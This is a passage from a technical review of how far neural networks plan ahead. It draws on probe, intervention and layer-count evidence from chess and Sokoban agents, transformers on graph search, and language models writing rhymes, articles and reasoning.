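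One remedy would be to score puzzles at layer 13 as well as at the output. The layer 13 readout picks the right move in 43.7% of the forgotten puzzles, but in only 76.7% of those that the full network solves, and it plays about 600 rating points worse overall. It can therefore supplement the output score but not replace it. Counting a puzzle as solved whenever *any* layer gets it right would also count lucky guesses.

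The same reversal occurs outside chess. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) describes it in language models that count the letters in a word. The correct count can be read from early layers, but later layers suppress it. The task involves no planning, so the result doesn't measure how far ahead a network plans. It does suggest that in other networks too, a wrong output is poor evidence that the network failed to compute the right answer.

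The override can also distort comparisons between puzzles of different depths. If the deeper puzzles in a collection begin with sacrifices more often, a network that avoids sacrifices will score worse on them even if it looks equally far ahead in every puzzle. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing only puzzles that begin with the same kind of move, such as a quiet move.

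## Does a network's architecture limit how far it can plan?

Counting a network's layers might put an upper bound on its planning horizon, which probes, interventions and puzzles can't do because they can all miss a plan. A layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, so if every further step of a plan requires at least one layer, the number of layers limits the plan's length. This argument doesn't require finding where the network stores the plan. The limit depends on how many steps one layer can add to a plan and how many layers contribute to one decision.

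### One square per layer

The DRC agent that plays Sokoban runs nine layers in sequence before each action. Each layer updates the board's squares with *kernels*, small grids of weights that it applies at every position. Each kernel covers 3 by 3 squares, so a layer can move information by only one square in any direction.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues worked out from these weights how a plan grows. When a path channel marks a push to the right on one square, one kernel activates the same channel on the next square to the right, which extends the route forwards. Another activates it on the square to the left, which extends the route backwards. Routes grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and a route is complete when the two meet. Other kernels turn corners by passing activation to a channel for a different direction. Their weights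 are smaller, so a route usually runs straight until something blocks it. Walls produce negative activations, which the same kernels carry back along a blocked route, erasing it.

Nine layers can therefore extend a route by nine squares from each end, enough to join a box to a target 18 squares away within one action. The reach is slightly farther on the first action, because the layers that process the board image already cover about four squares in each direction.

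In practice, plans grow more slowly than the architecture allows. On a 20 by 20 level, routes extended 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target in the first four steps, although the 36 layers run in those steps could have extended them 36 squares. In the corridor test by Bush and colleagues, each extra thinking step added about four squares. The route in that test grew only from the far end, so the limit was nine squares per step, one for each layer. Two steps would have been enough to cover the longest corridor, but the agent usually needed four, including the one in which it acted. An activation may need several layers to become strong enough to pass on, and the network may also use some layers to erase routes that hit walls.

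### Nine squares are not nine steps

Even within one action, a limit of nine squares still allows a plan longer than nine steps, because the kernels work everywhere on the board at once. With four boxes and four targets, eight routes can each grow by nine squares, for a total of 72, which is more than the 64 squares on the playable board. The agent also has to walk between pushes, so a plan with only a few short box routes can take dozens of steps.

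The network feeds the average and maximum of its activations over the whole board back to every square, so some information skips the squares in between. A distant part of the board could influence the action this way, although such a summary probably can't describe a route.

Memory is a bigger problem for layer counting. The agent keeps its activations from one action to the next, so at each action it extends the plan it has already made. After five actions, 45 layers have contributed to that plan. The agent depends on this stored plan. Clearing it from the path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while clearing the other channels cut it by 10.5%. There are only 37 other channels, so Taufeeque and colleagues also cleared 37 randomly chosen path channels, which still cut the share by 41.3%.

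In another experiment, they wrote two unfinished routes into the agent's memory before it started a level. Both routes led from the same box to the same target, but one was 13 squares long and the other 7. When each route lacked its last two squares, the agent completed both and chose the longer one. When the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter one. The experiment used only one level, but it suggests that the agent continues from whatever plan its memory holds and favours the route that is finished first.

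### Waiting for more layers

Every time step adds nine layers, so the agent can plan further by waiting. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that the 4.7% gain from six thinking steps was concentrated in levels with longer solutions. In levels that the agent solved only with this extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't wait. Beyond 16 thinking steps, the success rate fell slightly.

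The agent also takes extra time of its own accord. It sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step costs it 0.1 points of reward. The researchers recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium-difficulty levels, and most began within the first five steps. On hard levels, they compared steps in cycles with other steps at the same point in an episode:

| Measure of the box plan | In cycles | Outside cycles |
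|---|---|---|
| F1 score at the start | 51% | 68% |
| Gain in F1 per step, in percentage points | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Growth in length per step, in squares | 2.03 | 1.37 |

The plan was worse when a cycle began, and it improved faster during the cycle. Part of the difference in length may arise simply because pushing a box removes a square from the plan, and the agent pushes no boxes during a cycle.

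Better evidence comes from making the agent wait instead of walking in cycles. Giving it six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early cycles. The researchers also stopped the agent just before it began a cycle and made it stand still for the number of steps the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same path as before for 30 steps or more. The agent seems to need the time that a cycle takes rather than the movement itself.

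We therefore can't use the number of layers per action to bound how far ahead this agent plans. The count would have to include the layers run at every step since the level began, and the agent can increase it by pacing back and forth. Counting layers would work better on a network without memory. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent built as a ResNet, which keeps nothing between actions, so each of its decisions uses the same number of layers.

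### A plan that fades

More thinking time does not always produce a longer plan. Taufeeque and colleagues built zig-zag levels of increasing size, each with one long winding route. The agent solved them up to 15 by 15 squares and failed from 16 by 16 onwards, however many thinking steps it had. Their later study found a likely cause on a 40 by 40 level, where the activations weakened as a route grew and the plan could not extend beyond 10 to 15 squares.

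A simple model illustrates the problem. If each extension passes on 90% of the activation, 21% remains after 15 squares and 1.5% after 40. Multiplying the kernels by 1.2 raises the 90% to 108%, and the signal no longer fades. (In the real network, other functions stop activations from growing without limit.)

The researchers made this kind of change to the real agent by scaling up the kernels that update its memory. They also replaced its final output stage, which accepts only 10 by 10 boards, with a small probe. The agent, trained only on 10 by 10 boards, then solved the 40 by 40 level. The study's main text gives the scaling factor as 1.4, but its appendix attributes the result to a factor of 1.2. According to the appendix, the plan got stuck in a loop at 1.4 and other activations changed chaotically. A factor of 1.2 also raised the limit on zig-zag levels from 15 by 15 to 25 by 25.

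The failure at 16 by 16 therefore came from the strength of the trained weights, not from a shortage of layers or time. In the unmodified agent, fading limits how many squares a single route can cover, but a plan can contain several routes.

### Why layers are not steps in a transformer

A convolution combines information only from neighbouring squares, but an attention head can link any two positions. A transformer can therefore join two finished pieces of a path in one layer, however long the pieces are.

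Suppose the input lists eight links, from A to B, from B to C and so on up to I, and the network has to find where A leads. A network that follows one link per layer needs eight layers. A faster method updates every point at once. Each point starts with a record of the point one link ahead. In each layer, the network looks up the point in that record and copies what *its* record contains:

- After one layer, A's record contains C, C's contains E, E's contains G and G's contains I.
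- After two layers, A's record contains E, and E's contains I.
- After three layers, A's record contains I.

The reach doubles with each layer, so *n* steps need only log₂ *n* layers, rounded up.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied a task in which a transformer makes *k* jumps through a string of letters. Each jump goes from the current letter to the letter that followed its last earlier occurrence. They proved that log₂ *k* + 2 layers, rounded down, are enough. They then trained transformers with two to six layers on up to 16 jumps. Four layers were enough for 4 jumps, five for 8 and six for 16, matching the formula, and the attention patterns resembled the method in the proof.

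How fast a transformer's range grows with its number of layers depends on its design. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) prove that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can determine which points are connected in graphs up to 3^*L* links across, so two layers are enough for eight links. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) construct a transformer with *k* layers (*k* ≥ 3) that can detect a target up to 1 + 2^(*k* − 3) links away. It needs six layers to cover eight links, because its first and last layers do other work.

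| Layers | One link per layer | Ma and Sojoudi's construction | Doubling | Tripling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 27 |
| 6 | 6 | 9 | 64 | 729 |
| 15 | 15 | 4,097 | 32,768 | 14,348,907 |

Leela has 15 layers, so the last row shows how little can be inferred about the horizon from a layer count alone. The row is not a forecast for chess, because these methods work on graphs whose links are all in the input. A chess network has to work out which positions its moves lead to, and the number of positions multiplies with every ply.

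### Proofs that more layers are necessary

These constructions show what a given number of layers can do. An upper bound requires a proof that fewer layers cannot do it. Sanford and colleagues proved that the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to log *k*, assuming a well-known conjecture about parallel computing. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) proves a similar result for a wider class of graph tasks under the same conjecture, with exceptions for very wide networks and for those that get an enormous number of blank extra tokens to compute with.

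The proof implies that a network with *L* layers can reach at most about 2^(*cL*) steps, for some unspecified constant *c*. With 15 layers, the limit is about 33,000 steps if *c* is 1 and about a billion if *c* is 2.

Even this loose limit does not apply to Leela. The proof assumes that each position in the network holds much less information than the whole input, but Leela has 768 activations on each of its 64 squares, so one square can hold the entire board. The theory also assumes that each position can compute any function of the information it holds, which would allow Leela to do everything in a layer or two. Finally, the proof covers only networks that are correct on every input, so a network that fails on some inputs could look further than the limit on others.

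Text that a language model writes has the same effect as the Sokoban agent's memory, because the model can reread it and run all its layers again. Ma and Sojoudi show that a transformer with two layers can search a whole graph this way. It writes down each point it visits and backs up from dead ends, but looks only one link ahead in each forward pass. Sanford and colleagues prove that a transformer with a single layer needs at least *k* written tokens to make *k* jumps, unless it is very wide.

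### Training can leave capacity unused

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* describes a six-layer transformer that could not search deeper than 14 steps. Another transformer of the same size was trained on searches of up to 20 steps and handled them almost perfectly, so the limit of 14 came from the training examples, not the number of layers. On larger graphs, the transformers had more trouble learning to search at all, and adding parameters did not help.

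Training examples can also be too hard. Ye and colleagues prove that graphs within their simplified network's reach push it towards the general method, while graphs beyond its reach push it towards a rule of thumb based on how many links each point has. When they kept the training graphs within reach, standard transformers learned the general method too. The shape of the graph also matters. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025), transformers became nearly perfect on grids but failed to generalise on graphs made of separate chains.

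### Testing the methods on networks with known algorithms

If researchers know how a network plans, they can check whether probes, interventions and puzzles give the right horizon. The best candidate for this check among trained transformers is the six-layer network in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024), which finds paths in trees with 16 points. It receives the tree's links in shuffled order, a starting point and a goal, then writes the path from the start to the goal. It solved 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees.

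The network works backwards from the goal. Its first layer attaches each link's starting point to its end point. Each later layer can climb one link, so the climb from the goal covers at most five links. The network can handle longer paths than this layer count suggests because it also climbs from other points at the same time. It stores these partial paths at token positions that it no longer uses for anything else, and the last layers join them. When that is not enough, the network uses a rule of thumb that favours neighbours with further branches.

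Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account with probes and interventions. A linear probe could read the partial paths after the fourth layer with an F1 score of 93%. Replacing the activations that store these paths had no effect when the goal was up to four links away, little effect at five links and a clear effect beyond that. Tests on short paths alone would have wrongly suggested that the stored paths were useless.

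This is not an independent test of the methods, because the researchers used the same methods to establish the algorithm. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* has a similar limitation, because it reconstructed its network's algorithm by changing attention entries one at a time and patching the input. It found that the network stores, for each point, the set of points within reach, and that each layer enlarges these sets. The path-channel study comes closest to an independent test, since its analysis of the weights helped to explain why earlier probes had steered the Sokoban agent's movements so poorly. None of these studies measured one network's decodable horizon, causal horizon and solved depth and compared them with a known answer.

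Ma and Sojoudi's construction would make this possible, because they chose its weights and proved how far it looks. With six layers, it detects a target up to nine links away. Each method could go wrong on it in a way that researchers can predict:

- **Probes.** The network stores which points are within reach, but not their order. A probe that had to name the seventh point on the path might fail, while one that had to say whether the target is within reach of a given neighbour should succeed.
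- **Interventions.** Altering the stored information about a target nine links away should change the next move. At ten links it should change nothing, so any effect there would be a false alarm.
- **Puzzles.** When the target is too far away, the network moves to the first unvisited neighbour in a fixed order. With two neighbours to choose from, it would be right about half the time, and a pass mark of 50% could make its solved depth look unlimited.

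## How far ahead do language models plan what they write?

In text, a step can be a token, a word that the model is working towards, or a stage of reasoning such as counting one digit. The same model can appear to plan far ahead when measured in one unit but only a short way ahead in another, just as a poet may decide to end a line with "rabbit" before knowing what the fifth word will be.

Whatever the unit, the horizon includes only what comes after the current choice. If a model writes "an" because it predicts that "accountant" will follow, its horizon is at least one word.

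### Predicting tokens by position

Offset probes for text began with *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether a single *hidden state* in GPT-J-6B, a six-billion-parameter language model, could be used to predict tokens at least two positions ahead. A hidden state is the set of activations at one token after one layer, and training shapes it to help predict the next token. At some layers, the researchers could reproduce the model's own later predictions with more than 48% accuracy. This accuracy does not by itself show that the model plans, because stock phrases and grammatical habits can make later tokens predictable.

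*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* applies the idea to written reasoning. Its probe, Tele-Lens, converts a hidden state *H* into a new state that the model's own output step can read:

*H′* = GELU((*H* + *e*) *A*) *B*

The matrix *A* reduces the state to 256 numbers, GELU is a simple nonlinear function applied to each number, and *B* expands the result to full size. The vector *e* sets which token the probe predicts, from one to eight places ahead. With small changes, the same design predicts the final answer or the total length of the reasoning.

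The researchers used it on Qwen3-32B, an open model, and on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model that they trained on the test tasks with reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-32B, *A* and *B* contain about 2.6 million weights, more than fifty times as many as the probe that Jenner and colleagues used in chess. A probe that large could do some computing of its own, so its failures are more informative than its successes.

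Three of the 12 tasks need an explicit procedure. In Parity, the model must determine whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list; in Cycle, whether a path joins two points in a graph; and in Subsum, the last digit of the largest sum of any subsequence. Five other tasks are mathematics or logic problems, and the remaining four mostly test knowledge or reading.

For the task-trained model, the probe's top five guesses usually included the true token only for the next two tokens. The paper counts the token the model is about to write as the first of these, so only the second is a step ahead. The probe stayed accurate further ahead on Parity and Cycle, but the reasoning in those tasks follows a template, and a probe can predict much of it without reading any plan. Qwen3-32B's tokens were harder to predict on every task.

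### When does the answer appear?

The final-answer probe predicts what the answer will be, regardless of its position. The result is cleanest for parity. The model counts the digits one at a time and then states the answer, so the researchers could check the probe after each digit. The table shows the probability that the probe gave the right answer, where chance is 50%.

| Digits still to count | Task-trained model | Qwen3-32B |
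|---|---|---|
| Two | 51% | 52% |
| One | 51% | 51% |
| None | 97% | 94% |

With one digit left, both models are at chance. That digit is available in the prompt throughout, so looking one stage ahead would have been enough. The answer becomes readable only when the one remaining step is to state it. On Cycle, this happens once the written reasoning has completed a path or a loop.

The researchers call this a myopic horizon. They also treat the task-trained model as an upper bound on planning for these tasks, because its reasoning is shorter and more decisive. It is reasonable to guess that this model would plan further, but the results don't rule out longer plans, since a probe can miss a plan in either model.

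The answer may also come late because whether the total will be odd doesn't affect which digit the model should count next. For the same reason, computing the answer early would not extend the model's planning horizon, even if a probe could find that answer.

By contrast, on CommonsenseQA and MMLU, two sets of multiple-choice knowledge questions, the probe beats chance within the first few tokens of reasoning. But on almost all tasks, the probe's early guesses are less accurate than the answers the model gives without written reasoning. The researchers conclude that the model has a rough impression of the answer but has not planned the steps to reach it.

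The probe's early predictions can be used to avoid some reasoning. When the probe was confident within the first five tokens, the researchers made Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning and answer immediately. The model skipped reasoning on 16.2% of the CommonsenseQA questions, 12.4% of the MMLU questions and none of the Parity problems, and its average accuracy over all tasks fell by 0.03 points.

### Information shared with later decisions

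*Internal Planning in Language Models* replaces the probe with a measure that needs no labels. The researchers trained small models, built like GPT-3 Small, on text from a formal grammar and on path-finding. They then trained a second network to compress everything a model computes before its first output token into a single code from a fixed list. Another network did the same for the final-layer state behind each later token. If *x* is the early code and *y* the later one, the *mutual information* between them is

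*I* = the sum over all pairs of *p*(*x*, *y*) × log[*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))]

where *p*(*x*, *y*) is how often the two codes occur together. If the codes are unrelated, *I* is zero. If each has two equally common values that always match, *I* is one bit.

On grammar text, the shared information fell to about a fifth of its starting value by the tenth token after the first. The grammar's rules are largely local, so most of the early computation concerns the next few tokens. The shared information persisted in path-finding, where the prompt lists the links of a graph in random order and the model has to write a path from start to goal. On paths with two intermediate nodes, the early computation shared more information with the second node than with the first. The researchers suggest that the second node is easier to identify because it is next to the goal, and that the model may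 work backwards from it, as a person might.

Part of the contrast may come from differences between the tasks rather than in planning. A path-finding prompt contains the whole graph, so it nearly determines every node of the answer. Early and late computations that depend on the same prompt will share information even if the model works out each node only when it reaches it. Grammar text allows many continuations, so the prompt determines much less of what follows. The paper uses the measure only for comparisons within a setting and warns against treating it as a direct measure of planning.

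The same study looked for plans that the models did not carry out. Each graph had two correct paths and one decoy, and the researchers considered only the problems a model solved. They measured how much information the model's early computation shared with the unused correct path, and divided this by the amount it shared with the decoy. Some of the models had learned to predict several tokens at once instead of only the next one.

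| Nodes in path | Training | Unused path ÷ decoy | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Next token | 7.60 | 92% |
| 4 | Several tokens | 6.29 | 88% |
| 6 | Next token | 1.45 | 60% |
| 6 | Several tokens | 1.82 | 85% |

All the ratios exceed 1, so before writing anything the model had distinguished nodes that lead to the goal, including some it never used, from nodes that don't. This doesn't show that the unused path affected its choice. Cruz tested for such an effect in chess by patching one line and observing the other. The 60% may also be weak evidence of planning, because if the decoy leaves from the start node, as it seems to in the paper's sample graph, a model that picked one of the three branches at random and followed it would succeed two-thirds of the time.

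### A planned word with no fixed place

Suppose a model plans to end a line with "rabbit", and the line is equally likely to end 6, 7, 8, 9 or 10 tokens from now. A probe for the eighth token could detect "rabbit" perfectly, but predicting it would be correct only 20% of the time, because in the other lines the eighth token is some other word. A probe for the last word of the line, wherever it falls, would be right every time. Offset probes missed the Sokoban agent's routes for the same reason.

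In the rhyming couplets in *Where's the Plan?*, the rhyme word came on average eight tokens after the line break. A probe trained to predict that word from the line break did far better than a probe trained to predict the token eight positions ahead in general text, which did no better than its baseline. The comparison is only suggestive, because the texts differ and a rhyme narrows the possible words. Training both probes on the same couplets would be fairer.

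This weakens the evidence for the two-token figure in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, but it does not affect the Parity result, because the final-answer probe does not depend on position.

### Changing the rhyme

The best-known intervention comes from a 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, described in *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a second line to rhyme with it. The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote any of those words, the researchers found active *features* for "rabbit" and "habit". A feature is a pattern of activation that stands for one concept. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they injected features for "green", the line ended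 in "green", although that does not rhyme.

This example supports a lower bound of three words on the planning horizon, rather than the full length of the line, even though the model represented the rhyme from the start of the line. Both versions begin "His hunger was", so the first word that differs is the fourth, "like" or "a", and "rabbit" comes three words after "like".

The Anthropic study covered a few examples in one closed model. Maar and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They collected first lines from ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ain" and words ending in "-ick". To push a model from one family to another, they computed

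*s* = 1.5 × (average activations for the new family − average activations for the old family)

and added *s* at a single token near the end of the first line. The models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the right one, except for a few with the weakest rhyming ability.

Steering the rhyme is evidence of planning only if the words before it also change to suit the new ending. Otherwise, the model could be ignoring the rhyme until the last word and then looking back at the first line. For example, after "Soaring above", Gemma2 9B would normally continue "where true joy will sing", but when steered towards "-ight", it continued "bathed in a golden light". Steering made "bathed" about 30 times as likely as "where", which had been overwhelmingly more likely before. In both versions the rhyme comes four words after the word that changed, which supports a planning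 horizon of at least four words in that line. Maar and colleagues chose such positions because steering had a large effect there, so these positions are not typical.

They also ran a test over whole sets of couplets. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in that word with no indication that it should rhyme. All the models chose a word from the right rhyme family more often than chance. When a line had been steered toward a new family, they chose a word from that family almost as reliably as they chose the original family for ordinary lines. The preceding words had evidently set up the rhyme. However, the last word or two before the rhyme may be enough to produce this result, since most readers would also guess "light" after "bathed in a golden".

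In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads carry most of the first line's influence on the rhyme in the second. They attend to the end of the first line from every token of the second, but mainly affect word choice near the end of the second line. Typical planning horizons are therefore probably shorter than the second line, even though the rhyme is available throughout it.

### Does planning grow with scale?

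Hanna and Ameisen studied a simpler case in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The model has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is", and the right next word is "an" because "accountant" comes after it. The two smallest models always wrote "a". Success on cases that need "an" rose with model size and passed 80% in the largest model.

The researchers used *transcoders*, auxiliary networks that break a model's computation into features. They found features for "accountant" that were active before the models wrote the article. Setting these features to zero made the models write "an" less often, and multiplying them by five corrected many of the models' errors, including in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Multiplying random features did not help. The same interventions barely affected cases that need "a", which a model can get right by default.

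The "accountant" features influence the choice of "an" mostly through intermediate features, some of which represent the choice of article. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by freezing all the other features, so that the "accountant" features could act only directly on the output, and most of the effect disappeared. This is evidence against the explanation that the model writes "an" simply because the two words often occur together. The models also wrote "there is" when the coming number was 1, which is hard to explain by treating "is 1 dog" as a single long word.

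Their results on couplets were much weaker. They suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words before it did not seem to prepare for it. When they removed the last word of the second line, a steered model completed the steered and original versions with the new rhyme about equally often.

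Weak preparation over the last few words would fit both this result and the seemingly contradictory one from Maar and colleagues, who also tested Qwen models. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering while the model filled in the last word, so the steering could supply the rhyme whether or not the preceding words helped. Maar and colleagues removed all information about the rhyme, which makes a small contribution from the preceding words easier to detect. They also steered the whole activation, while Hanna and Ameisen steered only selected features, using a rule that missed many rhyme features. Hanna and Ameisen did find features in the larger models that prepare for short phrases, such as a "night" feature that becomes active before the model writes "in the night".

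### Where the rhyme is stored

*Where's the Plan?* tested which token holds a model's information about the rhyme in a couplet. The researchers patched in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme, at either the last word of the first line or the line break. In most models, only patching the last word changed the rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word stopped having this effect at about layer 30. Patching the line break then began to change the rhyme, producing the other rhyme in up to 63% of completions. Five attention heads accounted for about 90% of the line-break effect.

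Apart from the rhyme word itself, they call only the line break in Gemma-3-27B a site of planning. But where a model stores the rhyme matters little for estimating how far ahead it plans. A model that attends to "fright" before every word can choose those words to suit "night", while one that copies the rhyme to the line break might not use it until the last word. The patching experiments scored only the final rhyme, so they can't show whether the rhyme influenced earlier words. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the line break worked well in only two models, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, yet their test detected preparation for the rhyme in all 23 models.

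### Planning or improvising

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* offers two criteria for telling a plan from improvisation:

- **Future-token encoding.** The feature pushes the output towards a particular later token, as read with the logit lens.
- **Precursor influence.** Subtracting the feature early on changes the next token, changes at least one token between it and the later one, and removes the later token from the text.

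A feature that meets both conditions counts as planning. If it pushes the model towards a later token but matters only immediately before that token, the model is improvising. The definition doesn't fix a distance, so it applies however far ahead the planned word is.

The researchers applied it to Gemma-2-2B. Given the carrot line, the model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no feature met both criteria. The features for "habit" mattered only at the last word, so this small model improvised its rhyme, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned one. On 60 programming problems that the model solves, the method found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and left 36 unclassified.

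One of the 13 asks for a function that sorts pairs by their second value. The model writes "sorted(marks", then a comma, and eight tokens later the "1" that selects the second value. Suppressing features for "1" made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma. Taken at face value, this result implies a planning horizon of eight tokens, well beyond the two that Tele-Lens could usually read.

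This evidence is less secure than it looks. If the model closes the bracket instead of writing the comma, it never writes the rest of the line, so removing any feature the comma depends on would also remove the "1". The case for planning therefore depends on whether the feature represents a coming "1". It might instead represent the instruction to sort by the second value, which is in the prompt. The earliest "1" feature is in the network's first layer, at the word "sorted". In another problem, the earliest planning feature is also in the first layer, at the word "find" in the task description, 162 tokens before the choice it is supposed to influence. It is hard to believe that the model has worked out a digit in a formula so early in the network.

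Planning can also produce wrong answers. Without instruction tuning, Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one failure, the model was preparing for both the right token and a wrong one, and suppressing the wrong one led it to the correct formula.

### Preparing for later, or leaving breadcrumbs?

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) describes two reasons a hidden state might predict later tokens. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something specifically for a later token, even though it is useless for the current one. In the *breadcrumbs* explanation, the model computes only what helps with the current token, and the result happens to help with later tokens too.

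Ordinary training encourages pre-caching. Through attention, the model uses the hidden states of earlier tokens to make later predictions, so training it to reduce a later error also changes how it computes those earlier states. Wu and colleagues blocked the training signal from later tokens to earlier states, which they call *myopic training*, and measured how much worse the model became.

An experiment with an artificial task showed that transformers can pre-cache, which means computing values before they are needed. Some outputs in the task required the sum of the sines of the ten previous inputs, so the efficient solution was to compute each sine as its input arrived. An ordinary two-layer transformer learned to do this, while a myopic one did only slightly better than always answering zero.

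The result was different on real text. GPT-2 reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, where lower is better. A version that could not use information from earlier tokens reached 5.33. Myopic training therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of context, which favours the breadcrumbs hypothesis. In the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size and was no longer negligible in the largest.

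The size of the gap also depends on the experimental setup. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained tiny models on children's stories and got losses of 2.53 and 3.29, a gap more than six times as large as Wu and colleagues found. Wu and colleagues still let later errors adjust the attention weights on earlier tokens. Rofin and colleagues blocked that too, which may explain much of the difference.

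They then looked at individual features in Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they removed it and calculated

*Q* = change in predictions for all later tokens ÷ change in the prediction for the next token

Rofin and colleagues use a measure, *Q*, that is high for features that serve mainly future tokens. They trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further on. If those maps worked by reading pre-cached information, they should have used mainly high-*Q* features, but they relied more on low-*Q* ones. Rofin and colleagues conclude that look-ahead in language models comes from breadcrumbs, which are features computed to predict the next token that also help predict later ones, and not from implicit planning.

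That conclusion is sound for what offset probes detect in general text, and it is a good reason not to read their scores as a planning horizon, but it goes too far as a claim about planning. When a model works out "accountant" in order to write "an", the computation helps with the next token, so myopic training would allow it and the feature could have a low *Q*. Conversely, a model could pre-cache a great deal without affecting its present choice. So neither the loss gap nor *Q* bounds how far ahead a model plans.

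### How short-sighted are they?

The Parity and rhyme results are compatible because training rewards planning where a later word affects which word is best now. A model that can write out its reasoning gains little from computing the answer while it is still counting, but a model that is to end a line on "light" does better if it writes "bathed" first. "Myopic" therefore describes how these models work through a written calculation, but it is too strong as a general description. The interventions support a planning horizon of one word in many small models and about four words in the clearest rhymes, but none of them shows that these are upper limits.

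Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, or 70 billion in one study. These figures may not apply to much larger models, since Hanna and Ameisen found that planning grew with size. Parity would be an easy way to test this. If a model can count a long list without writing anything down, a probe may be able to read its answer while many digits remain.
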